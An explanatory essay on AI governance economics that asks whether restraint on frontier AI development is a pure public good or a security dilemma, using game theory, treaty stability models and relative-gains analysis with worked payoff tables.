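# Relative military and economic advantage and why AI restraint is not a pure public good

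## Restraint, public goods and competition for position

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, and restraint means deliberately slowing, capping or pausing its development. Most calls for restraint come from a fear that AI systems will soon become too capable for people to understand or control. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The main obstacle, which they also named in their statement, is that every company and every country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone (reprinted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

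That pressure could come from either of two sources. In climate policy, each country would like lower emissions but would rather others paid to cut them. In arms control, each country fears what a better-armed rival might do to it, and by arming in response it alarms the rival. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed this pattern in 1978 as the security dilemma. Restraint on AI has features of both problems, and the remedies differ, so it matters a good deal which features dominate.

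### What restraint would consist of

The mildest proposals slow AI development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), chief executive of the leading AI company Anthropic, uses "pacing" to mean a rate of progress that gives companies time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it. Companies would continue to train new models. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, defines pacing in a way that is easier to measure. A country paces when its laboratories run frontier research below full speed, for instance under a cap on the computing power they use for it, while existing AI stays in use.

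Governments could also slow the release of models rather than the research behind them. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the international agreements Amodei has in mind. The easiest to reach would be a ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Tests that every model must pass before release would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on AI systems that build their own successors would be harder still.

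Other proposals would halt frontier development for a time. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked for a six-month pause in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Its October 2025 statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually every cognitive task. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence is safe and the public supports it.

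Scher, Abecassis and colleagues draft a possible treaty for such a prohibition in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs that take more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. These limits are tight. By the paper's figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the maximum. Because better algorithms get more out of the same computing power, the draft also restricts some research. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

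### The two tests of a public good

Economists call a good public if it is non-excludable, meaning that people can't be kept from enjoying it even if they haven't paid, and non-rival, meaning that one person's enjoyment leaves just as much for everyone else. National defence is the usual example within a country. An army that deters invasion protects tax evaders as well as taxpayers, and the birth of another child doesn't reduce anyone's protection.

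A lower risk of a global AI catastrophe passes both tests. Suppose a group of countries, by slowing AI development, halves the chance that an AI system escapes human control with disastrous results worldwide. The group cannot reserve the lower risk for its own citizens, and Brazil's added safety does not reduce Japan's. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to the harm, calling uncontrolled superintelligence a "public cost" because it threatens both the state that builds it and that state's rivals.

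If restraint only lowered risk, the problem would be ordinary free riding, which means enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it. But the two tests apply only to the lower risk, not to the other effects of restraint. When a state slows down while its rival speeds up, the balance between them also changes, and the rival gains at the state's expense.

### Three costs of holding back

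Scher and colleagues say their own proposal would mean giving up useful AI capabilities, ceding the American technological lead and burdening industry and financial markets. These three kinds of drawback change in quite different ways once other states join in.

The most obvious costs of restraint are effort and lost income. Somebody has to pay inspectors, leave expensive chips idle and forgo sales of models that are never released. The sums are large. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), roughly 40 percent of the US stock market now depends on expectations about AI.

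Restraint also delays benefits that a country would have enjoyed whatever its neighbours did. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a two-year delay would lead to a great many deaths, even in a world with no rival powers.

States also lose when a rival gains ground on them, because they put some value on their military and economic standing relative to others. This value can be called their positional stake. American politicians talk about AI in these terms. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects examples, including a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation that the United States fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first, and President Trump's declaration that whoever wins AI wins. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024)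 notes that "advantage is necessarily relative", so one state can lead only if another is behind.

Lost ground is therefore a transfer. What one side loses in standing the other gains, and if both hold back equally nobody loses any. A formula from Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, makes the split exact. They model two competing AI developers, and although they have firms in mind they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Write A₁ for a developer's own capability and A₂ for its rival's. The developer earns profit at the rate

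exp(αA₁ − βA₂), with α > β > 0.

Its own progress raises its profit, the rival's progress lowers it, and equal progress by both raises the profits of both, since α is larger than β. The exponent can also take this form:

αA₁ − βA₂ = (α − β)A₁ + β(A₁ − A₂).

The term (α − β)A₁ is what the developer gains from its own progress regardless of who is ahead. The term β(A₁ − A₂) is the value of its lead. The rival's formula contains the same term with the opposite sign, so the two sum to zero. If one developer pauses while the other advances by one unit, the exponent of the one that paused falls by β, and the other's rises by α − β for its progress plus β for its improved position. If both pause, each forgoes α − β, and neither gains or loses β from a change in position.

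Equal restraint preserves an existing lead, and a state that is behind may object to this. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Concerns about relative position can therefore still make negotiations over terms fail, even when both sides know that neither would lose ground under the agreement itself.

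### How separate contributions add up

Public goods also differ in how much each contributor matters. Economists use the term "aggregation technology" for the rule by which separate contributions combine into the total supply of a good. In *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett (2010) sorted global public goods into five types on this basis. Single best effort goods, such as asteroid defence, can be supplied by one country or coalition. Weakest link goods, such as disease eradication, depend on every country, because a disease that survives in one can spread again to the rest. Aggregate effort goods depend on the combined actions of all countries, as slowing climate change depends on their total emissions. Mutual restraint goods consist in countries not doing something, such as testing nuclear weapons. Coordination goods are common standards, such as those for measuring time.

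Barrett also classed nuclear non-proliferation as mutual restraint. A country saves money by skipping its emission cuts, but it spends a great deal to build a nuclear arsenal. AI Impacts (2016), a research group that applied Barrett's scheme to advanced AI, noted that many countries have strong incentives to maintain a deterrent despite the expense. In Barrett's classification, mutual restraint therefore needs no scheme for sharing costs, while aggregate effort does. Agreements of both types are hard to enforce. AI Impacts classed the technical work of making AI safe as a single best effort, which one capable country might well do for everyone. It considered keeping any one country from seizing the benefits of superintelligence a problem of mutual restraint.

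AI restraint also partly resembles a weakest-link good. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the more advanced of the two developers, so a pause by the one that is behind does not lower it. The least restrained developer near the front sets the level of safety for everyone. This matters because, as Arce and Sandler (2001) explain in *Transnational public goods*, the aggregation rule shapes the game that states play. With a weakest-link good, nobody gains by contributing more than the smallest contributor, and the stable outcomes are those in which everyone contributes the same amount, whether high or low.

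### Three orderings of the same four outcomes

When two states can each race or hold back, each faces four possible outcomes: it races alone, both hold back, both race, or it holds back alone. Three well-known games differ only in how a state ranks these outcomes.

- In a prisoner's dilemma the ranking from best to worst is racing alone, mutual restraint, a mutual race, holding back alone. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, and both end up with an outcome that they like less than mutual restraint.
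- In a trust game, mutual restraint moves to the top, above racing alone. Each side holds back if it expects the other to, and races if it does not.
- In deadlock, racing alone comes first and a mutual race second, ahead of mutual restraint. Neither side wants an agreement at all.

A small example shows how one situation can turn into any of the three. Racing brings a state 2 units of income and other benefits, and a state that races alone also takes 3 units of standing from its rival. If one or both states race, each suffers the full expected harm from a catastrophe, H. If neither races, each gets zero.

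| Outcome for one state | Sum | H = 1 | H = 4 | H = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 2 + 3 − H | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 − H | 1 | −2 | −4 |
| It holds back alone | −3 − H | −4 | −7 | −9 |
| Resulting game | | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust game |

The game is a deadlock when H is below 2, a prisoner's dilemma when H is between 2 and 5, and a trust game when H is above 5. The prisoner's dilemma range is 3 units wide, which equals the positional stake. If the two states did not care about their relative standing, this range would disappear, and the game would change directly from a deadlock to a trust game as H rose.

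Not every prisoner's dilemma comes from competition for position. If harm instead adds up as emissions do, with each racing state inflicting 1.5 units on both, and the positional stake is zero, racing alone is worth 0.5, mutual restraint 0, a mutual race −1 and holding back alone −1.5. This is still a prisoner's dilemma, caused entirely by free riding. Restoring the stake of 3 raises the payoff from racing alone to 3.5 and lowers the payoff from holding back alone to −4.5. The ranking of outcomes stays the same, but the temptation to cheat and the damage from being cheated are both much larger.

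Common descriptions of the AI race fit both a prisoner's dilemma and a trust dilemma. Axios called the AI companies' situation a classic prisoner's dilemma because everyone may be safer if all slow down together, while a company or country that slows alone risks defeat. Both statements are also true of a trust dilemma. The two games differ in whether a state would still want to race if it were sure that its rival was holding back, and Axios's description leaves that open. Katzke and Futerman think that for superintelligence a well-informed state would not, so they call the contest a trust dilemma. The critics whom Roussel and colleagues set out to answer say that it would, because racing is the better choice whatever the rival does.

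Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does in both deadlock and a prisoner's dilemma, so it can be difficult to tell the two apart by watching how the players behave. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory game with payoffs per round of 2.4 for playing unsafe alone, 2 when both play unsafe, 1 when both play safe and 0.6 for playing safe alone. Each round is a deadlock, because two unsafe players do better than two safe ones. But unsafe play also builds up a risk of disaster for the player over the whole race. Once that risk can reach about 13 percent, mutual safety has the higher total expected payoff, although playing unsafe stays tempting in every round. Two governments could therefore see the same race as different games if one is considering the next quarter and the other the next decade.

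What diplomacy can do depends on which game states are in. In deadlock, they have nothing to negotiate until one of them changes its estimate of the danger or the prize. In a prisoner's dilemma, promises are worthless without a penalty for breaking them. In a trust game, states mainly need good evidence that the others are holding back.

The calculations above assume two states, but the real number is disputed. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A pact between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would last until the next developer caught up, probably in a couple of years. On those figures, a few states could delay development for some time, but a lasting halt would need nearly everyone. Economists who calculate how large a treaty can grow before its members do better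 by leaving have mostly studied problems like emissions, where states do not compete for position. It is still unclear which of the three orderings fits frontier AI and how many states an agreement must keep in.

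## The view that restraint is a public good

On this view, a state that slows its frontier AI makes every other state safer as well as itself, but it gets only a small part of the added safety and bears the whole burden of slowing down. It therefore slows down too little, for the same reason that countries cut their emissions too little. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes investment in AI safety as a free-rider problem of this kind. People who hold this view treat the loss of position to rivals as a side issue.

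The best argument for the view is that the harm would cross borders. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the product of an international meeting of AI scientists, points out that a malfunction in one place can cause damage anywhere. It adds that a few notorious incidents could turn the public against AI everywhere, so even competitors have reason to work together on some safety research. Rivals have cooperated in a similar way before. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites the November 2024 agreement between the United States and China that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

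The view also has practical appeal because economists have studied free riding among states for decades and have remedies for it. States can share costs, pay reluctant states to join or restrict trade with those that stay out, all without rivals having to trust or like each other.

### Which parts of AI safety are public

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) examines the idea in most detail. Its sixteen authors work at universities and policy institutes in Britain, China, the United States and elsewhere. They argue that companies will supply too little safety because they bear its costs but cannot capture most of its benefits, and that states may supply too little for the same reason.

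In their account, the avoided catastrophe fits the definition well, and so does safety knowledge. A company can keep a new method for inspecting a model's inner workings secret for a while, but AI researchers have traditionally published their work, and such methods tend to spread.

The inputs to safety work fit the definition of a public good badly, because computing power, research money and skilled people are scarce, and whoever has them can keep others from using them. Some of the outputs fit badly too, because the same work often makes AI more capable, which Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". Testing protocols, shutdown mechanisms and incident response procedures are fairly easy to separate from capabilities, but research on making models more reliable, or on getting them to pursue the goals people intend, is not. A government might keep that research to itself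 to protect a technological lead, even though sharing it would make everyone safer.

Restraint is in one respect a purer public good than safety research. A training run that never happens produces nothing a rival could copy, although it does give the rival time to catch up. Blomquist and colleagues write that states may be reluctant to spend on safety if they fear that competitors will put the same resources into offensive AI or economic gain. They therefore do not hold the pure public-good view, which leaves out this fear. That view is still worth working through because it makes a definite prediction about how many states will stay in an agreement.

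### Why a fourth member leaves

No court can force a sovereign state to join or remain in a treaty, so an agreement lasts only if its members prefer to stay. Economists usually analyse this as a two-stage game. States first decide whether to join. Then the members choose the level of restraint that is best for them as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself. The coalition is stable if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. According to *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026), economists first devised this test in 1983 for price-fixing cartels. Barrett applied the same reasoning to environmental treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994).

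Suppose there are n identical states. State i holds back by an amount qᵢ, which could stand for months of delay or computing power left unused, and Q is the total for all states. Each unit of restraint gives every state a benefit b. Restraint costs the state that provides it qᵢ²/2, so the first units are cheap and later ones become steadily more expensive. Each state's payoff is

bQ − qᵢ²/2.

An outsider counts only its own benefit. One more unit brings it b and costs it roughly q, so it stops at q = b. The k members of an agreement count the benefit to all k of them, so each one goes on to q = kb. Total restraint is then

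Q = k × kb + (n − k) × b = b(k² + n − k),

and each member's payoff is

b²(k² + n − k) − k²b²/2 = b²(n − k + k²/2).

If one member leaves, the k − 1 that remain reduce their restraint to (k − 1)b each, and the leaver drops to b. The leaver's payoff becomes

b²[(k − 1)² + n − k + 1] − b²/2 = b²[n − k + (k − 1)² + 1/2].

A member stays if the payoff from staying is at least as large as the payoff from leaving. The terms b² and n − k cancel, which leaves k²/2 ≥ (k − 1)² + 1/2, or

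k² − 4k + 3 ≤ 0.

The left side factors into (k − 1)(k − 3), so the condition holds only for k between 1 and 3, and no agreement with four or more members is stable. At k = 3 a member is indifferent between staying and leaving, and by convention it stays.

Neither n nor b appears in the condition, so the agreement is limited to three states whether the world has ten or two hundred. A greater fear of catastrophe (a larger b) makes every state hold back more, but it does not enlarge the agreement.

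Here are the payoffs with ten states and b = 1:

| Members | Restraint by each member | Payoff to a member | Payoff to an outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 9.5 | 95 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 11.5 | 112 |
| 3 | 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 143 |
| 4 | 4 | 14 | 21.5 | 185 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | – | 500 |

A state considering whether to become the fourth member would get 14 by joining, compared with the 15.5 it already gets outside. Barrett's *The economics of international agreements* (1995), a study for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, gives the same example in larger units, with 5,600 for joining and 6,200 for staying out.

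A fourth state would refuse to join even though the existing members would reward it by increasing their own restraint. If it joined, the three members would each raise their restraint from 3 to 4, and the newcomer would raise its own from 1 to 4. Total restraint would go up by 6, which is worth 6 to the newcomer, but its costs would rise by 7.5, from 0.5 to 8, so it would lose 1.5 overall. The third member broke even, with an extra benefit of 4 and an extra cost of 4. As the agreement grows, each newcomer has to increase its restraint by more, and each additional unit costs more than the last, while each existing member still adds only one unit in return.

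The damage depends heavily on how many states there are. In *Participation Games and international environmental agreements*, Karp and Simon (2012) derive a formula for the share of the possible gains that a three-member agreement secures in this case. The share is 100 percent with three states, because all of them are members, but it falls to 45 percent with five, 12 percent with ten and about 0.1 percent with a hundred.

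This is better news for AI than for the climate, because nearly every country emits greenhouse gases but only the few that can build frontier AI have any frontier development to hold back. If only the United States and China counted, the model would predict that both sign. Barrett reached a similar conclusion about environmental treaties in *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, the last chapter of the FAO study. His main success story is the four-party North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911. It banned hunting seals at sea, and Russia and the United States gave Japan and Canada part of their annual catch as compensation. If one party broke the rules and the others could not agree on a remedy, any of them could start the process of ending the treaty, which would leave all four worse off. The prospects for AI worsen as more states approach the frontier, which could happen within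 a few years of a pact between the leaders.

### Large agreements and small gains

Some treaties have well over a hundred members, so the limit of three cannot apply to every agreement. In Barrett's 1994 explanation, a stable agreement can be of any size when each further unit of restraint adds less benefit than the last, but large agreements form mainly where cooperation would gain little. Economists call this the paradox of cooperation. For thirty years the evidence for it came mostly from simulations, until *Barrett's paradox of cooperation* (Finus, Furini and Rohrer, 2024) gave a full analytical proof.

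The paradox also appears in a simpler case, which may be closer to an AI pause because a state either joins or doesn't. Suppose each of ten states can pause or carry on. Each state's pause benefits every state by 1, and the pausing state loses c. Karp and Simon show that the stable number of members is then c, rounded up. If c is 2.5, three states pause. None of them gains by leaving, because the other two would then lose more than they gained by pausing, and they would stop too. Together the ten states gain 22.5, out of a possible 75. If c is 8.5, pausing leaves members better off only if at least nine states join, so the stable agreement has nine members, but even a pause by all ten would gain only 15.

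Barrett thought that the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, might have changed countries' behavior less than its long list of members suggests. An official American estimate from 1988 put the treaty's benefits to the United States at about $3.6 trillion and its costs at $21 billion. By that estimate, the United States had ample reason to act without a treaty, since it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion by making the same cuts alone. The same could happen with AI. If the leading governments became convinced that the next generation of models would probably escape their control, each might stop without a treaty, and a treaty among them would be easy to sign but would change little.

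States also deal with each other repeatedly, which ought to help. If each threatened to abandon restraint for good after a single breach, any number of states could sustain full cooperation, provided they cared enough about the future. Barrett objects that nobody would believe the threat, because after a breach all of them would do better to negotiate a new agreement than to go on punishing each other. In the FAO study, he allowed only punishments that states would actually carry out, and the paradox returned. In one set of simulations, of rich countries paying poor ones to protect wildlife, up to 71 countries could sustain full cooperation when the gain from it was 0.02, but only three when the gain was 1,823.

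Karp and Simon argue that this pessimism is less general than it seems because it depends on an assumption about marginal cost, the cost of the next unit of restraint. If marginal cost rises in a straight line, as in the calculation above, the stable number is three. If it rises faster and faster, the number is at most two. But if it flattens out beyond some point, an agreement of any size can be stable, even when the gains are large.

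We can see why by splitting the fourth member's decision into two steps. First, it alone raises its restraint from 1 to 3 to match the existing members. This brings it a benefit of 2 at a cost of 4, so it loses 2. Then all four go from 3 to 4 together, which brings it a benefit of 4 at a cost of 3.5, so it regains 0.5. If marginal cost rose only a quarter as fast beyond 3 units, the four members would instead go from 3 to 7, and each would gain 2 from the second step, just enough to cancel the fourth member's loss from the first. For all ten states to stay in, marginal cost could rise only one sixty-fourth as fast after the ninth unit as before it.

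Costs do sometimes flatten, as in Karp and Simon's example of a country that generates its electricity from coal and can switch to gas or solar power, where each technology has a roughly constant cost. Restraint on AI might behave similarly if most of the expense came at the start, when countries had to train inspectors and idle data centres, and each further month cost little more. But each further month might instead cost more than the last, since the medicines and products a country forgoes would probably become more valuable the longer it waited. Even if costs did flatten, an agreement of three remains stable as well as the larger one, so states could get stuck in the smaller agreement.

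Other economists have found different ways past the limit. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, show that an agreement can be large if its members cooperate only partially, though such agreements tend to be shallow and short-lived. Harstad, in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, starts from the fact that the average environmental agreement has 25 members. In his model, large agreements can survive if they limit emissions but leave investment in clean technology to each country. When a member leaves, the others sign only a short agreement while they wait for it to return, and they invest less in the meantime. This also hurts the country that left, which gives members a reason to stay. The limit of three members therefore seems to depend on one convenient set of assumptions, while the incentive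 to let others do the work is much harder to remove by changing the assumptions.

### If one reckless developer is enough

All of these calculations add up the contributions of separate states, but for a weakest-link good, only the smallest contribution counts. *One bad apple spoils the barrel* gives the example of protection against aircraft hijacking, since hijackers can choose the airport with the worst security.

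Caparrós and Finus (2016), in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, put this rule into the same two-stage game and got nearly the opposite result. The benefit b and the cost q²/2 stay the same, but the benefit now depends on the lowest q among all the states. A state can't free-ride by holding back less than the others, because that lowers everyone's safety, including its own, and any effort beyond what the others make is wasted. Each state would like everyone to choose q = b, which is also best for the group. If the states are identical, they can all restrain themselves without a treaty, and an agreement of any size is stable.

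Real states differ, and the least worried one sets the level of restraint for all. Suppose one state has b = 1 and another has b = 3. The first will go no further than 1, and the second has no reason to exceed that, so their payoffs are 0.5 and 2.5. Their combined payoff is highest at a level of 2, where they get 0 and 4, but the first state would lose by agreeing to this. If the second state paid the first 1, they would get 1 and 3, and both would be better off than when acting separately. Caparrós and Finus prove more generally that, among unlike states, no agreement that improves on acting separately is stable without payments, and that with suitable payments at least one always is.

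Which rule fits AI depends on how dangerous a single racing developer is. Suppose five developers each have an independent chance p of causing a global disaster. If p is 1 percent, the total risk is about 4.9 percent, and it falls to 3.9 percent when one developer stops. Each developer adds about a percentage point, much as each emitter adds to total emissions, so everyone is tempted to leave the stopping to others. If p is 50 percent, the total risk is 97 percent, and it falls only to 94 percent when one developer stops. Most of the benefit comes when the last ones stop. People who think disaster is unlikely but possible should expect free riding, while those who think any developer of superintelligence would probably lose control of it should regard restraint as close to a weakest-link good.

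Only states near the frontier count as links. Scher and colleagues, who proposed the treaty against superintelligence, think no agreement is viable without both the United States and China. Other states could become links later. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes plans to share AI technology and resources with states behind the frontier in return for joining, much like the payments in Caparrós and Finus's result.

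Under the weakest-link rule, both full participation and universal racing can sustain themselves. In the example with identical states, every common level from zero up to b is stable, so a state will hold back only if it believes that the rest will too. Racing can also be an equilibrium in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a disaster would end both developers' profits and its likelihood depends on how far the leader's capabilities are ahead of safety research. This can happen even if safety research advances almost as fast as capabilities possibly could. Competition for profit also drives that result, so it isn't a clean test of the weakest-link rule, but it shows that a shared danger may not be enough to make developers slow down.

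### Competitive costs in climate policy

A defender of the public-good view can also object that critics oversimplify climate policy. When a country taxes carbon, its steel becomes more expensive, and some production moves to countries without a tax, taking jobs and exports with it. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, calls this trade leakage and distinguishes it from free riding. Blomquist and colleagues expect AI developers to move to places with lighter rules in a similar way, which they call "regulatory flight." If restraint puts countries at a competitive disadvantage in both cases, climate and AI may differ only in degree.

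The comparison is also encouraging, because Barrett found that leakage can help hold an agreement together. The Montreal Protocol banned trade in ozone-depleting substances with countries that had not joined. Trade bans usually hurt the countries that impose them too, so others may doubt that they will be enforced. But these members had their own reason to enforce the ban, since they did not want production to move abroad. When Russia later threatened not to comply, the other parties threatened to restrict trade, and this worked. For the climate, Barrett thought in 1999 that a border tax would be necessary but impractical, because nobody could work out the emissions behind every traded product. The European Union has since adopted such a charge for steel, cement and a few other goods.

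Similar measures could apply to AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that democracies admit AI services to their markets only if the services meet verifiable safety standards. The review of treaty proposals describes a plan for an international body to certify states. Certified states would then have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. A company that moved abroad to escape the rules would lose its best customers.

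These measures answer the commercial half of the objection quite well, but they do much less about military power. A country that loses its steel industry can buy steel from abroad, and a payment can make up for the lost income. But a state that trains a powerful model for its own armed forces or intelligence services needs no foreign customers, and it would still have the model if other countries closed their markets to it. Money would also do little to reassure a government that expected to be at a rival's mercy. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* itself predicts that states that do not cooperate will sacrifice safety to preserve their relative capability, and it proposes an alliance of democracies, which leaves out China.

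The defender is therefore right about lost sales and relocated companies, where AI differs from steel mainly in the sums involved. The comparison fails to the extent that a lead in AI lets one state threaten another. Such a lead would also change the stability calculation, because a member that leaves would improve its position relative to its rivals as well as avoid the losses from restraint.

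## The view that restraint is a security dilemma

On this view, states race mainly because they fear what a rival could do to them with better AI. Each would stop racing if it could be sure of its own safety. The lost money and delayed benefits from holding back are minor concerns by comparison.

The political scientist John Herz gave the security dilemma its name in 1950. Herz argued that groups with no authority above them fear that others will attack or dominate them, so they build up power for protection. That makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst too. No group ever feels entirely safe, so the build-up continues even if none of them set out to conquer the others.

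Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked why states ever manage to cooperate. He started from Rousseau's stag hunt, a trust game. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, the rest get nothing. States also face the problem Herz described. For example, Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy strong enough to do that could also cut off Germany's trade and isolate its colonies.

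Jervis thought the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more than anything else. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was safe enough on its island to wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria had strong powers all around it and could not wait, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs. This fear was also central to the American argument over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed the United States could survive if the Soviets were ahead for a time, while its advocates expected a Soviet lead to be catastrophic. Much of the disagreement about racing in AI is likewise about whether a country could safely spend a few years in second place.

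### Attack, defence and telling them apart

According to Jervis, the severity of the dilemma depends partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage. Suppose one state spends an extra dollar on forces that could attack, and its rival can restore its own safety with 50 cents of defence. If the first state responds in the same proportion, it spends 25 cents, and the added spending by both sides levels off at about two dollars in total. If offsetting each dollar instead takes $1.50, each response is larger than the last, and the arms race has no natural end.

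When attack has the advantage, states also gain by striking first and can't wait for clear evidence of what a rival is doing. A mistaken belief that attack has the advantage can have the same effect. In 1914, trenches and machine guns gave defence an overwhelming advantage, but Bismarck's quick victories had convinced European governments that the side that moved first would win, and this belief added to the pressure for war.

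The severity of the security dilemma also depends on whether outsiders can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A state can't occupy its neighbour with forts, but it might with tanks and mobile heavy artillery. When the two kinds of preparation look different, peaceful states can recognise one another, get some warning of an attack, and agree to ban the weapons most useful for attacking. Jervis wrote that an advantage for defence only eases the security dilemma, whereas a clear distinction between the two kinds of preparation comes close to abolishing it. The situation is most dangerous when attack has the advantage and states can't tell the two apart.

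Offensive and defensive capabilities are very hard to tell apart in frontier AI. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help its owner repair its own systems or break into other people's. The chips that train it could also train models for medicine. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), find that AI also blurs the related distinction between civilian and military uses. Algorithms that optimise supply chains can coordinate swarms of drones, and a drone network that monitors crops could switch to battlefield reconnaissance with minor adjustments. A government that sees a rival building a new data centre therefore learns that the rival is becoming more capable, but not what it plans to do.

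Vaynman and Volpe think governments could restore part of the distinction between military and civilian technology. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, the missiles stood in hardened underground silos, while the space rockets remained above ground and used liquid fuel, so observers could easily tell them apart. For AI, Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that could, for instance, require military systems to run on separate hardware or carry verifiable marks. This might make AI-equipped weapons easier to limit, but it would not limit frontier models. Vaynman and Volpe think arms control cannot cover those, because inspectors would need access to a country's military and economic secrets.

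Whether AI favours attack or defence is less clear. In another chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, James Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to let any state safely attack a rival with a well-protected nuclear force. Jervis held that such forces have the same effect as strong defences, since both sides can have them at once and neither gains by striking first. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power could fall behind in AI without risking its survival, and the dilemma would be fairly mild for such states. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about AI. A government that feared a disarming attack might strike first even if such an attack was technically impossible. A lead in AI that grew by itself would also have much the same effect as an advantage for attack, because a state that waited for proof that its rival was racing might never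 catch up.

### Why states compare their gains

In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that states judge an agreement partly by how much it helps the other side. Without a world government, today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy, so a state may refuse a deal that would make it better off if its partner would gain more. Grieco wrote a state's utility as

U = V − k(W − V),

where V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k measures how much the state minds a gap between them. He expected k to be larger between enemies than between allies, but never zero.

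Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced states' concern for relative gains to the constraints they face rather than to their preferences. The two states in Powell's model care only about their own gains, but either can later use what it has gained to attack the other. Some unequal deals cannot last if the losses from war would be low enough to make attacking a real option, but if those losses would be too high, states stop worrying about who gained more. The concern is then an effect of a state's security environment and needs explaining, as the essay *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* emphasises.

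A calculation cruder than Powell's shows how a fear of force can look like a taste for rank. Suppose that war will come with probability p, and that for each unit by which its rival has gained more, a state will lose L in that war. Its expected payoff is

V − pL(W − V),

which is Grieco's formula with k equal to pL. If L is 5, a 10 percent chance of war makes k equal to 0.5, and a 5 percent chance makes it 0.25.

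That difference can be enough to change the game. Suppose that each of two states gets 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. This is a trust game. Now let each state subtract r times its rival's payoff from its own. (Dividing Grieco's formula by 1 + k gives this form, with r = k/(1 + k).)

| Outcome for one state | Value | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
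|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 − 4r | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| It races alone | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 − 2r | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| It holds back alone | −3r | 0 | −0.75 | −1.5 | −3 |

If its rival races, a state does better by racing too, whatever the value of r. If the rival holds back, racing is better when 3 > 4 − 4r, or r > 1/4. Above that value, the trust game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. At r = 1, each state cares only about the gap between them, so they gain nothing from an agreement.

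The 10 percent chance of war corresponds to an r of 1/3, and the 5 percent chance to an r of 0.2. Halving the risk of war would therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma back into a trust game, even if the technology and its benefits stayed the same. The effect may be weaker with more than two states, as Duncan Snidal argued in 1991, because a state can lose relative to one rival while gaining relative to another.

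### Balanced terms and reciprocity

Suppose an agreement is worth 5 to one state and 3 to the other, perhaps because a cap on computing power hurts the second state more. If the second state cared only about its own payoff, it would accept, since a mutual race would bring it 2. But at r = 0.5, it subtracts half of the other state's payoff from its own. It then values the agreement at 3 − 2.5, or 0.5, and a mutual race at 2 − 1, or 1, so it refuses.

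The first state could even things out by paying the second 1 unit. In a climate treaty, that payment would leave the first state 1 unit worse off. Here it would leave it 1.5 units worse off, because its rival's gain counts as a further loss of 0.5. States in this position would do better to negotiate balanced limits from the start than to agree on unequal ones and pay compensation.

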